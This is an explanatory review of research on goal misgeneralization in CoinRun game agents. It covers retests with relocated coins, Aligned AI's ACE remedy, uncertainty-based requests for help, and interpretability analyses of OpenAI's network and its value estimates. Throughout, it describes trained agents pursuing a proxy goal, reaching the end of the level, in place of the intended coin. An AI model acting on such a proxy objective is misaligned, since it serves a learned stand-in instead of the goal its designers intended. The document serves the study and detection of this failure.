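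This calculation treats the trained agent as fixed. Training with a different random seed would produce a different network with its own coin rate, but the researchers report a single figure with no spread between runs. If coin rates varied between runs with a standard deviation of, say, 3 points (an invented figure), about one run in nine would beat the scripted policy by 3.63 points or more even if the average trained agent were no better than that policy. The 50,000 levels are therefore good evidence about this agent but much weaker evidence about agents trained this way in general.

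How an agent chooses actions from its probabilities can also affect its score. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* reports results for CoinRun agents trained for 8 million steps. On new levels, they averaged about 5.7 out of 10 when they sampled actions from the actor's probabilities and about 3.6 when they always took the most probable action. The difference may well be smaller after 200 million steps, but Armstrong and colleagues do not specify which method they used, and even a fraction of that difference would change the size of their gap.

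### Whether better survival explains the gap

Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent beats the script only because it has learned to avoid monsters and lava and not to get stuck. A forum post announcing the work, *Alignment can improve generalisation*, calls this explanation "likely". To check it, the researchers watched the agent play and saw it continue right past the coin. That is evidence against coin-seeking, but to measure survival they would have had to count how often each policy died or got stuck before it reached the coin.

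Other published scores allow a rough check. To pick up a coin by accident, a character has to get as far as the coin and then touch it on the way past:

chance of collecting = chance of getting that far × chance of touching the coin.

If survival is the whole explanation, the trained agent should get as far as the coin more often than the scripted policy, but both should touch the same share of the coins they reach.

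The masked agent finished about half of the ordinary levels. Three trained PPO agents on Hugging Face's *PPO Agent playing procgen-coinrun-easy* averaged 8.1 to 9.1 points out of 10, so they finished 81% to 91% of levels. If dangers and relocated coins are both spread evenly along the level, a policy that finishes a share p of ordinary levels gets as far as a relocated coin in a share (1 − p) / (−ln p) of cases. That share is 72% for the masked agent and 90% to 95% for the trained agents.

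With those figures, better survival alone would have raised the coin rate from 55.50% to between 69% and 73%, but the agent reached only 59.13%. Survival more than accounts for the gap, which is surprisingly small. The agent seems to have touched only 62% to 65% of the coins it reached, compared with 77% for the scripted policy.

This estimate is crude. The Hugging Face agents played an easy version of the game for only 64 episodes each, and if relocated coins tend to lie near the start, survival matters less than the formula implies. Still, survival alone would produce a gap of 3.63 points only if the scripted policy finished between 70% and 80% of ordinary levels. That seems too high, because the masked agent was trained to play as well as possible without seeing and finished only half.

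A skilled agent might touch fewer of the coins it passes for ordinary reasons. The script's random jumps may hit extra coins, whereas a practised jumper may leap over a ledge and the coin on it. Caution can also make an agent miss coins. Touching the coin ends the episode, so a monster just behind the coin is no danger to a policy that runs into the coin first, but an agent that stays back from the monster misses a coin that the script would have hit.

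### What each baseline can show

Unlike the scripted policy, the trained agent can see hazards and the coin, and it has its own style of jumping. The 3.63 points are the net effect of all these differences. Fewer accidental touches could mask a weak pull towards coins, and better survival could produce the same surplus with no pull at all. Hiding the coin from the trained agent, as Shah and colleagues did, avoids this problem because the agent's skill and habits stay the same.

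Anyone can reproduce the scripted policy from a one-sentence description, which is not true of the invisible-coin baseline in the 2022 paper. It also works well for the simpler question of how much of a 59% score an agent could get without looking.

In a footnote, Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their score is quite different from the results plotted in 2022. One of the 2022 paper's authors confirmed to them that the earlier work had used a different baseline and that their scoring method was reasonable. The baseline can't fully explain the difference, because it doesn't affect the trained agent's own score. The studies also measure different outcomes, since the 2022 graph shows how often agents miss the coin and reach the end, while the retest reports how often they collect it. The agent in the retest missed the coin in 40.87% of levels, including those where it died or got stuck,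 so goal misgeneralization in the 2022 sense happened in at most that share of levels.

### Two levels in which the agent misses the coin

Armstrong and colleagues describe two levels in detail. In a short one, the agent jumps over the coin, reaches the wall at the right-hand end and keeps jumping against it until time runs out. The coin stays on screen the whole time, below and to the left of the agent, so a limited view does not explain the agent's failure to collect it.

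The researchers take this as clear evidence that the agent is following a reward for getting to the right. The level is strong evidence against the rule "go to the coin, wherever it lies", although the agent had never seen a coin to its left in training. The result fits the end-of-level, wall and move-right readings equally well. The jumping doesn't favour any of the three, because a network that had learned any of these rules could jump at a wall. Even an agent whose destination was the wall or the end of the level might keep jumping after it arrived, since training episodes always ended there and it never had the chance to learn to stop. Jumping is also how a character gets over most obstacles in CoinRun.

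In the other level, the coin lies on an edge with monsters behind it, and the agent stays on the left and never goes near it. The researchers think the agent is waiting for a way around the monsters so that it can continue right. This behavior rules out the simplest move-right explanation, in which the agent presses right whatever it sees. Any rule about going right, the wall or the end of the level has to be combined with a learned response to danger.

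Under the 2022 definitions, this second level would count as a capability failure, because the agent reaches neither the coin nor the end. Yet an agent pursuing the coin could have finished the level easily. So the wrong objective can produce failures that look like a lack of skill, and an outcome-based count of misgeneralization leaves them out. The researchers chose these levels as illustrations and give no counts, so it is unknown how common such failures are.

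### The ACE agent

Armstrong and colleagues ran the retest to show off a remedy. Their company, Aligned AI, has a proprietary method called ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, which is meant to find out what else a reward might have been for. They applied it to CoinRun in these steps:

- an agent trained on ordinary levels, which supplied examples of situations with and without reward, each made up of two successive frames and a grey bar encoding the action;
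- it then explored 50 levels with relocated coins, moving mainly right, and saved the first 50 steps of each without receiving any reward;
- ACE compared the new frames with the old ones and produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting to the right and one for getting the coin;
- a person looked at one high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the coin, which is one bit of information;
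- the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with relocated coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

The researchers also tested a "prudent" version that skips the human choice and maximizes the average of the two candidates. All the trained agents played 50,000 levels.

| Policy | Coin collected | Lead over the scripted policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted, always right | 55.50% | – |
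| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE agent with human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the result as a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent. That figure compares the two agents' leads over the scripted policy. The ACE agent collected about 21% more coins than the standard agent.

The comparison is uneven because the standard agent had never met a relocated coin, while the ACE agent had explored and trained on levels of the same kind as the test levels, though not on the test levels themselves. A fairer control would have given the standard agent the same 100,000 extra steps with "get to the right" as its reward. The score of 71.70% does not prove coin-seeking on its own, because it falls within the range that better survival alone might produce, according to the rough estimate above.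 The ACE agent's behaviour is stronger evidence. In the short level, it also jumps over the coin, but then it turns back for it, which a policy that only moves right would not do. In the level with the monsters, it goes straight to the coin.

The company is reporting on its own product, and the 2023 paper doesn't describe the algorithm in enough detail for anyone else to repeat the test. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for image and text classifiers. That version has a patent pending, and Aligned AI provided part of the funding. It trains several classifiers that must all fit the labelled examples. On unlabelled examples, it finds the cases where the classifiers already disagree most and trains them to disagree there with more confidence. In CoinRun, a frame with a coin but no end wall could distinguish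 a classifier that detects the coin from one that detects the right-hand end.

Daniels and colleagues concede that the method is sensitive to its assumption about how often the candidates give different answers in the new data. They add that classifiers can also learn to disagree about something irrelevant. In CoinRun, the researchers knew in advance which two candidates they hoped to find, and a person confirmed the right one. It is less clear how well the method would work in a task where nobody knows what the proxy is.

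### Whether the agent's own uncertainty flags the coin

A more modest remedy is for the agent to ask for help when something looks wrong. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this with a PPO agent that had trained with the coin always at the end of the level. Whenever the agent's uncertainty passed a threshold, a second agent, trained on relocated coins, chose the next action. The researchers tested five measures of uncertainty based on the actor's output, such as a low probability for its favourite action, on 1,000 levels each. With all five, the agent collected more coins than it did without help, but it asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than any of the five. A follow-up, *Learning to Coordinate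 with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), compared 23 methods of deciding when to ask across 19 environments and found none that was consistently best.

Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. Their main evidence is from two helper policies that they trained directly on relocated-coin levels to decide when to ask for help. The policy that received the raw picture asked in 11.4% of steps with a coin present and never without one. The policy that received only the agent's last internal layer before the output asked less often with a coin present (6.1%) than without (13.4%), and tended to ask near ledges instead. This suggests that the layer lacks information about the coin, but many of the coins lay on ledges, so the second policy could do well without using any such information. The agent's uncertainty at the wall could also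 be evidence against the claim, because the network might be registering the missing coin, but it might instead arise because the agent had hardly ever stood against that wall in training.

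## What a CoinRun network sees

Trinh and colleagues suspect that their agent does not represent the coin, which seems to contradict earlier work. In 2020, a team at OpenAI examined the network that Langosco and colleagues later reran on relocated coins, and found that part of it responds strongly to coins. Both results may be right, because the teams studied different networks, and a network can detect an object in its early layers but make little use of it in later ones. The OpenAI team concentrated on a layer much nearer the input, whereas Trinh and colleagues examined the last internal layer before the output.

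The OpenAI network trained for about 2 billion steps, ten times as many as the agents of Langosco and colleagues, and failed about one in 200 ordinary levels.

The team had cut the design from 12 convolutional layers to 5 to make it easier to study. As a result, the clearest object detectors ended up together in the third layer, called 2b. Its output is a grid over the picture, with 32 numbers at each position, one for each channel. Judging by the filter sizes, each position draws on a 24 by 24 pixel patch of the 64 by 64 picture, so a unit that detects coins can also respond to the wall beside the coin.

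### From activations to named features

The activations at layer 2b show which channels respond to a picture, but not whether those responses affect the output. To find out, the team applied integrated gradients, an attribution method, mainly to the critic's value estimate.

Let x be the picture, A(x) the activations at layer 2b, and F the rest of the network, so that the value estimate is V(x) = F(A(x)). A simple attribution method multiplies each activation by its gradient, which is how fast the value changes as that activation rises. This goes wrong where the value levels off. Suppose the value rises one for one with an activation up to 1, then stays flat. At an activation of 2 the gradient is zero, so the method attributes zero to the activation, even though the value would be 1 lower if the activation were 0.

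Integrated gradients instead raises all the activations together from zero to their actual levels and averages the gradients along the way:

attribution = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα.

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. In the invented example, the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the correct value. Over the whole layer, the entries sum to V(x) − F(0), where F(0) is the value estimate when every activation at layer 2b is zero. The team found that F(0) was about the same size as the average value estimate. Positive entries therefore indicate a better chance of getting the coin, and negative entries indicate a worse one. The team approximated the integral with ten values of α.

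This produces a number for every channel at every position, which is too much for a person to read. The team condensed it with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates a large table as a combination of a few patterns without negative entries. They sampled a few thousand frames and built a table M with one row for each position in each frame and one column for each channel. NMF then finds two smaller tables such that

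M ≈ W × H.

Each row of H is a feature direction, and W gives the strength of each direction at each position. Because attributions can be negative and NMF requires non-negative numbers, the team put the positive and negative parts in separate rows. Most of the directions were close to single channels.

To label a direction, the team looked at the patches of real frames that activated it most strongly. They had also tried generating images to maximize a response, but got only featureless clouds of colour. They attribute this to visual shortcuts that let a network play CoinRun by picking out small configurations of pixels, which behave unpredictably in artificial images.

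Labelling features by their strongest examples can also mislead, because a feature may put only a small weight on coins and still have coins in most of its strongest examples. One of the OpenAI researchers described this problem in a reply to *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a forum post that reran these tools on relocated coins. For example, one direction in the OpenAI network often responds to platforms without buzzsaws, although all of its top examples contain a buzzsaw.

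These directions matter most for the relocation experiments:

- coins;
- long left-facing walls, separately from short ones;
- buzzsaws;
- enemies moving left, with another direction for enemies or the agent moving right.

The end wall is a long wall that faces the approaching agent, so the network has separate directions for the coin and for the wall behind it. The wall direction comes from a factorization of the activations into 16 directions. When the team factorized the attributions into just four, the directions corresponded to buzzsaws, coins and the two kinds of moving figure, but not to walls. This is weak evidence that the coin matters more to the value estimate than the wall, because four directions leave out a good deal and the patches are large enough that the coin direction may include some of the wall's influence.

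### What else activates the coin feature

The coin direction also responds to the horizontal speed square in the top left corner when that square is white, meaning the agent is moving right at full speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the picture during ordinary play, because the episode ends before the agent can pass one. The network can therefore use the same channel for both speed and coins, because their positions distinguish them.

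Once an agent has run past a relocated coin, the coin is in the left half of the picture. The convolutional filters are the same everywhere, so the coin direction should still respond. But the later dense layers have separate weights for each region, and the weights for the left half never received a coin signal in training. This may partly explain why the agent in the retest by Armstrong and colleagues kept jumping at the wall with the coin visible behind it. It does not explain why agents run past coins, since a relocated coin usually comes into view on the right, where coins appeared in training.

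The coin and buzzsaw directions sometimes respond to the wrong objects. In one frame, the network responded to a curved yellow-brown background shape next to a wall as if it were a coin, and the value estimate rose from 95% to 98% for one step. In another, the crouching agent activated the buzzsaw direction, and the estimate fell from 94% to 85%. Neither error lasted long enough to affect what the agent did.

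Although the false coin resembles the only source of reward, a rise of just 3 points makes sense for a network that completes nearly every level, because seeing a coin adds little information except that the coin is close. With a discount of 0.1% per step, a coin that the agent is certain to collect is worth 95% of its reward at about 51 steps away and 98% at about 20. The false coin therefore had about the same effect as moving the end of the level 30 steps closer. The network may value coins highly mainly because they have been a good sign that a level is nearly finished, and the end wall is just as good a sign.

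### Splitting credit between the coin and the wall

The OpenAI team recognized this problem, having noticed that attributions sometimes have an unexpected sign. In one frame, the buzzsaw direction counted in favour of success at one position and against it at the next. Their best guess is that this results from correlations in the game, such as coins and long walls both appearing at the end of every level.

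They give a toy example. Suppose the value estimate ought to rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or it could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. If the coin contributes c and the wall contributes w, ordinary training requires only that

c + w = 2.

Two networks with different random seeds could satisfy this in different ways and still give the same estimates throughout training. Their estimates would differ once the coin had moved, because a coin alone would then change the estimate by c and a wall alone by w.

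In this simple case, attribution at least finds the network's c and w. It can't always do this, because a network may combine its signals in ways other than adding them. In the five invented rules below, C is 1 when the coin is in view, W is 1 when the wall is in view, and each is 0 otherwise. Every rule raises the value by 2 points when both are in view.

| Invented rule | Attribution to coin | Attribution to wall | Rise with coin alone | Rise with wall alone |
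|---|---|---|---|---|
| C + W | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3C − W | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| 2W | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 × C × W | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 × the smaller of 1 and C + W | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Three of the rules have the same attributions, 1 and 1, but a coin on its own is worth 1 point under one of them, 0 under another and 2 under the third. A critic can therefore show positive attribution to the coin on ordinary levels and still assign no value to a relocated coin. Even if the critic did assign value to a relocated coin, that would not show that the actor moves toward it.

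### Blinding the network to hazards

To check that the features affect play, the OpenAI team edited the network. For a feature direction v, they multiplied the weights of the next layer by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²,

which removes the part of each activation that lies along v and leaves the rest alone. As most directions are close to single channels, this is nearly the same as disconnecting one channel. The team then ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels and recorded what had killed the agent.

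| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Multiple or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Deaths by buzzsaw became about 34 times as common, while other deaths hardly changed. Chance can't account for the increase, since the standard error on the 12.76% is only about 0.3 points. The edit against left-moving enemies was a little less precise. It also raised deaths from right-moving enemies, which may be because enemies can change direction. These results are better evidence than any attribution, because the team changed the network and the agent's behaviour changed as they had predicted. They are also evidence about the actor, which shares the edited layer with the critic.

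The edit only partly blinded the network to buzzsaws. When the team made the buzzsaws invisible instead, the original network died on them in 32.20% of levels, so the edit produced about 39% of the possible increase in buzzsaw deaths. Repeating the procedure raised this to about 50% at most before it damaged the agent's other abilities. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws, and may well have other ways of detecting coins.

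The team reports no edit that blinds the network to coins or to the end wall. Ordinary levels would have been a poor test of such an edit, because an agent has to react to a buzzsaw to survive but can collect a coin at the end of the level without reacting to it. A coin-blind network might therefore finish nearly as many ordinary levels as before, whatever rule it followed. Testing the edit on levels with relocated coins would be more informative. If the agent picked up just as many coins after the edit as before, the coin feature would have had little effect on where it went.

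Removing the coin direction everywhere would also remove some of the network's information about the agent's speed, and the agent might start to mistime its jumps. The experimenter could avoid this by setting the direction to zero everywhere except the top left corner, where the game displays the speed.

*Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft, describes a similar edit to a CoinRun agent with memory. The edit changed the agent's internal state so that a buzzsaw registered as a box, which is safe to land on. The draft reports that the agent then jumped onto buzzsaws much more often. It describes the same edit for chasms, but has placeholders where the statistics should be. It includes no such edit for coins.

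### The coin and the wall in other networks

Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, studied networks that predict reward in CoinRun rather than play it. Each network received two successive frames from a trained agent's play and predicted whether the agent had just earned the 10 points. The coin was always at the end of the level, as in ordinary training. Filan then used an image editor to alter 16 pairs of frames in which the agent reached the coin.

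One of his networks predicted an average reward of 9.7 for the original frames. The prediction fell to 6.0 when he moved the character and the coin together towards the left of the picture, and to 0.15 when he put the coin above the character, so that the character jumped up to it. The correct answer was 10 each time. A second network, which had trained for longer, did about as badly with the coin overhead (0.3). The networks had learned to recognize a coin in its usual arrangement with the character, and they predicted poorly when the arrangement changed. If a playing agent's coin detector is this narrow, it may barely detect some relocated coins.

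Filan also replaced the end wall with more platform, removed the coin, and put an enemy in the coin's place. He reports that none of these edits appeared to fool the networks, but gives no figures. So these networks, unlike the agents, seem to have tied the reward to the coin more than to the wall, even though the two always appeared together. A plausible reason is that the wall is in view for many steps before the agent touches the coin, and none of those steps earns a reward. A network that predicted a reward whenever it detected the wall would nearly always be wrong, while an agent that kept going right in those same frames would be acting correctly.

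He also tested how well simple linear readouts, called probes, could recover the distance between the character and the coin when both were visible. Always guessing the average distance gives a squared error of 1.83. A probe on the third of the five convolutional layers reduced the error to 0.86, but a probe on the last hidden layer reduced it only to 1.82. The probes averaged each layer over the whole picture, so they may have missed some information. Still, finding the coin most easily in the middle of the network and with difficulty near the output would reconcile the OpenAI result with that of Trinh and colleagues.

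More direct evidence that the wall matters comes from Ninja, a Procgen game in which the agent crosses a level from left to right to reach a mushroom. In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) trained PPO agents with an added module that sorts the network's internal states into eight groups. One group corresponds to approaching the mushroom. From a few frames, they conclude that the agent enters this state when the right-hand wall comes into view, whether or not it can see the mushroom. In one episode with the wall visible and no mushroom, the agent stayed in this state while moving back and forth on a ledge for a long time.

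A rule to press right would not by itself explain why the agent went back and forth, so the episode fits the wall reading better than the move-right reading. But it is a single episode, and the researchers did not test the agent with the wall removed. For CoinRun, Zhang and colleagues report only that their findings closely mirror those from Ninja.

### Readable features need varied levels

The OpenAI team could interpret layer 2b only in networks trained on many levels. Their "diversity hypothesis" is that a network develops readable features for an aspect of a game when training varies that aspect enough, and generally not otherwise. A network trained on few levels can memorize them instead of learning a general buzzsaw detector. The team don't claim that variety is always sufficient, since a feature must also be useful for the task.

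They tested the idea by training networks on seven different numbers of levels, with two networks for each number. Two researchers separately judged what share of each network's features was interpretable, without being told how many levels it had trained on. Every network completed more than 99% of its training levels. The table shows averages of the published figures.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of the four judgments |
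|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% | 70–96% |

The trend is clear, but the individual judgments are unreliable. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75%. The team also admits that the judges could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, because a network that has memorized its levels has a smoothly rising value estimate. They stopped judging when the trend seemed clear, which may have biased the result. They call the figures "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

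If the hypothesis is right, it also suggests a cause of the coin problem. CoinRun varies where platforms, buzzsaws and enemies are, and the network has readable features for such objects. The game always places the coin beside the wall, so training doesn't teach the network which of the two matters. More levels of the same kind would not help, since Langosco and colleagues already trained their agents on 100,000.

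### Five agents trained on ten levels

The hypothesis is a reason to be cautious about a more recent study of attention in CoinRun agents. In *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Pandev (2025) compared five agents. Two used standard learning algorithms, DQN and PPO, and the other three also received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. At five points during training, he made heat maps of the parts of the picture that influenced each agent. He reports that the agent with a curiosity module called ICM gradually came to focus on platform edges and collectible items, while the DQN agent's maps stayed diffuse.

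Each agent trained on only 10 levels, for 1 million steps. The smallest training set in the OpenAI experiment had 100 levels, and networks trained on it based their value estimates partly on irrelevant background objects. An agent with 10 levels could identify its position from any landmark, so a heat map centred on a ledge or a coin does not necessarily mean that the agent has a general detector for ledges or coins. Testing the agents on new levels would have helped to settle this, but Pandev reports no such test.

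To compare the agents' internal representations, he trained a separate image-compressing network on the frames each agent had collected. He then scored how neatly the compressed frames fell into clusters, from 0.46 for the ICM agent down to 0.28 for DQN. These scores depend on which parts of the levels an agent visited, and they don't measure the agent's own network. An agent that got further would supply more varied frames, even if its own network represented them poorly.

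Even with more levels, the heat maps would be ambiguous about the agent's goal. The coin and the wall are next to each other in every level he used, and Grad-CAM, one of his two mapping methods, gives only a coarse location, so a bright patch at the end of the level could correspond to either the coin or the wall.

### Newer tools and nearby games

Researchers have since developed more detailed ways to analyse networks. Circuit analysis traces which connections carry out a particular behaviour. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. As of October 2026, no circuit analysis or sparse-autoencoder study of a CoinRun agent appears to have been published, and such work is rare for game-playing networks in general. DuPlessie (2026), in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders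 Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, applied autoencoders to an agent with a simple task and noted that there had been little research outside language models. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) presents a network design that is easier to decompose mathematically and reports that it performs as well as a standard one on Procgen games including Maze and Heist.

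The study most similar to OpenAI's is also about Heist, in which the agent collects up to three coloured keys in a fixed order before it reaches a gem. The forum post *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which summarises a master's thesis, describes a network modelled on OpenAI's, with five convolutional layers. The researchers put different objects at the same spot in a maze and found that the same channels responded to all of them, but at different strengths. Sparse autoencoders did not separate the objects either. If a CoinRun network worked like this, a channel could stand for a coin at one strength and for something else at another. Labelling the channel by the examples that activate it most strongly would then reveal only one of its meanings.

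Even so, the researchers could control where the Heist agent went by setting the activations to zero in every arm of a maze but one. The agent went to the remaining arm every time. Researchers could run a similar experiment on a CoinRun network by suppressing the activations around the end wall or a relocated coin and checking whether the agent's route changes.

A simpler test for the critic would be to edit the picture and leave the network alone. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) did this with a PPO agent in Crafter, a survival game, by changing one part of the agent's observation at a time and comparing the value estimates. Its critic's response to a visible diamond depended on whether the agent had the iron pickaxe needed to mine it. Attribution can miss this kind of combination, as with the rule 2 × C × W above. In CoinRun, the test would need four versions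 of the same frame: one with both coin and wall, one with only the coin, one with only the wall, and one with neither.

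## How the value estimate responds when the coin moves

In *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI study of a CoinRun network, coins usually contributed to a high value estimate. Yet the same network ran past coins once they had been moved. In a 2021 forum post, jbkjr (Jack Koch, the 2021 paper's first author) and Langosco suggested that either the critic assigned high value to a relocated coin and the actor ignored it, or neither responded to it. Both are possible because the actor doesn't use the value estimate to choose a move.

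In the first case, the network would have learned something close to the intended objective without acting on it. In the second, even its prediction of reward would depend on a proxy.

### Three analyses of relocated coins

The researchers first ran the OpenAI attribution tools on levels with relocated coins. Their example frame from an ordinary level has clear positive attribution at the coin. They report that the coin generally no longer had any on the altered levels, but they don't give a count of frames.

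Next, the researchers recomputed the feature directions from rollouts on the altered levels. Ordinary frames had produced one direction that clearly seemed to detect coins. The new frames produced several directions with many coins among their strongest examples, but some of these also contained buzzsaws or coloured ground. No direction seemed to detect coins in all surroundings. The researchers suggest that how the network detects coins depends on context, though they call these results "somewhat inconclusive".

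The network was the same in both cases and only the frames had changed, so the new directions depend partly on which frames were used. An agent that misses the coin can stand at the end wall until time runs out, so frames of the wall may dominate a sample taken evenly over time. In an invented example, if 60% of episodes last 1,000 steps, 900 of them at the wall, and the rest average 60 steps, then about 87% of all steps are at the wall. The researchers do not say how they sampled their frames, so it is unclear whether this affected their result. A commenter, adamShimi, also pointed out that an analysis of different levels does not seem to invalidate the features found on ordinary ones.

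For the third analysis, the researchers plotted the value estimate over one whole rollout with a relocated coin. They thought it "plausible though not certain" that the estimate reacted to the coin, but it clearly rose much more when the agent was about to reach the wall at the far right. They considered this the clearest of the three results and concluded that both the critic and the actor had learned to favour the proxy.

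A single rollout is weak evidence, and adamShimi asked whether the researchers had tried more. Even with many rollouts, the plot would not separate the effect of the wall from the effect of progress through the level. An agent near the end of a level has few hazards left, so a good estimate of its chance of success should be high. For instance, if a level has four hazards and each kills the agent 5% of the time, the chance of success is 81% at the start and 100% after the last hazard. The wall is a reliable sign that the hazards are over, whereas a coin in the middle of a level is not. To separate the effect of the coin from that of progress, the researchers needed to compare frames from the same part of a level.

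### Objections from the OpenAI study's main author

Jacob Hilton, whom *Understanding RL Vision* lists as its primary contributor, replied to the post. He had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level, not the coin, but he objected to the analyses of the network's internals.

One objection was that the researchers had changed the game version along with the coin's position. A complete test would have four conditions:

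| | Coin at the end | Coin relocated |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | analysed in 2020 | missing |
| Procgen version | missing | analysed in 2021 |

Some of the lost attribution might have come from the missing speed squares, because the coin direction also responds to one of them. Hilton noted that his team had released weights and interfaces for both versions, so the researchers could check this.

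He also objected that they had used the altered levels both to choose the feature directions and to compute the attribution. The interface shows only a few directions, so if a relocated coin still had some positive attribution, but less than before, the coin direction might not be selected. The coin would then seem to have no value even though its value had only fallen. Hilton suggested choosing the directions on ordinary levels and then computing their attribution on the altered ones.

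The OpenAI team had already encountered a similar problem with unusual frames. Because NMF gives every frame equal weight, a few odd frames have little influence on the directions it finds. When an unusual event led to extreme outputs, a significant part of the attribution often lay outside all the chosen directions. The team's interface shows this part separately, as a "residual". A coin's contribution could also end up in the residual, where a reader who looked only at the named features would miss it.

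Even a real fall in attribution could have two causes. The attribution to a direction is roughly its activation multiplied by the average effect of that activation on the value estimate. The early layers determine the activation, and the later layers determine its effect. For example, a hypothetical activation of 4 and effect of 0.5 give an attribution of 2. If the early layers respond less to a relocated coin and the activation falls to 1, the attribution falls to 0.5. The same fall occurs if the activation stays at 4 and the later layers reduce its effect to 0.125. Hilton thought both were probably happening. Measuring the activation of the coin direction on relocated coins would have helped to tell them apart.

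His last objection, that a feature's strongest examples can misrepresent it, makes the second analysis hard to interpret. The several directions whose strongest examples show many coins might all be partial coin detectors, or they might mainly detect the buzzsaws and coloured ground that happened to be near the coins.

The 2022 version of the paper avoided most of these problems but did not repeat the 2021 analyses. Koch and colleagues trained their own agents on the Procgen version of CoinRun, which removed the mismatch between versions. They also compared the critic's final output directly, so their main result did not depend on any choice of feature directions or examples. They did not report the reruns that Hilton had suggested, and the paper leaves open whether the coin signal weakens in the early or the late layers. Trinh and colleagues found evidence that their agent's last internal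 layer lacks information about the coin, but that information could have been lost at any earlier point.

### Comparing frames with and without a coin

For the 2022 comparison, the researchers took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin visible and some without. They then averaged the critic's output for each stage, separately for the two kinds of image. In symbols, the effect of the coin at stage s is

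D(s) = average of V with a coin visible at s − average of V without one at s.

The critic's value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin had no discernible effect on it at any stage. The researchers conclude that the critic also misgeneralizes, because it assigns high value to the proxy instead of the intended objective.

The researchers' error bars are bootstrapped 95% confidence intervals. A program draws many samples from the images, each the same size as the original set and with repeats allowed, averages each sample, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. The researchers trained the agents with normalized rewards, so the critic's raw output is not a percentage chance of getting the coin. This doesn't affect the comparison, which depends only on differences between groups of images.

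Comparing agents at the same stage of a level addresses the main problem in the rollout plot. An agent halfway through a level has roughly the same distance left whether or not a coin is on screen, so progress should not cause a difference between the two groups.

The comparison is also better evidence than attribution because it includes the cases that training left out. Attribution can be the same for rules that treat a lone coin quite differently. The table applies the comparison to the five invented rules from the discussion of credit-splitting. C is 1 if a coin is in view and 0 otherwise, and W is 1 if the wall is in view and 0 otherwise.

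| Invented rule | Coin's effect away from the end | Coin's effect at the end | Value at the end without a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| C + W | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3C − W | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| 2W | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 × C × W | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 × the smaller of 1 and C + W | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Only the rule 2W fits both a high value at the end of the level and no effect of the coin at any stage. The researchers needed to test several stages because, under the rule in the last row, the coin adds nothing once the wall is in view. A comparison made only at the end of the level would have missed the coin's effect under that rule.

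The W in these rules could stand for anything that marks the end of a level, because the researchers varied the coin in this comparison but not the wall. The result is evidence that the critic assigns more value to the end of the level than to the coin, but it doesn't show which part of the image causes this.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) makes a general case for tests of this kind. Its survey of earlier work indicates that many researchers use saliency maps, which highlight influential parts of a picture, to explain what an agent has learned. It recommends using the maps to form hypotheses and testing them by changing the state of the game. When the experimenter changes the game instead of the pixels, the game still draws the picture, so the test doesn't introduce editing artifacts that were absent from the network's training.

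The OpenAI attributions suggested that the critic assigns value to coins wherever they appear. The 2021 attribution analysis tested this hypothesis by moving the coin, and the hypothesis seemed to fail, though Hilton raised objections. The 2022 comparison tested it again on the critic's output, with the same result.

### What the average could hide

The coin may still have an effect too small to detect. The researchers do not say how they chose the images, or whether each image with a coin had a matching image without one. Suppose there were four stages, each with about 119 images with a coin and 119 without. If the images were independent, the 95% interval for the coin's effect at one stage would be about ±0.25 standard deviations of the value estimates at that stage, so a smaller effect could easily go unnoticed.

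Matched pairs of images that differ only in the coin would be much more sensitive, because most of the variation between images comes from terrain and enemies, which would be the same in both members of a pair. With 119 such pairs and a correlation of 0.9 between the two values in a pair, the interval would shrink to about ±0.08 standard deviations. If many of the 950 images came from the same few rollouts, treating them as independent would underestimate the uncertainty.

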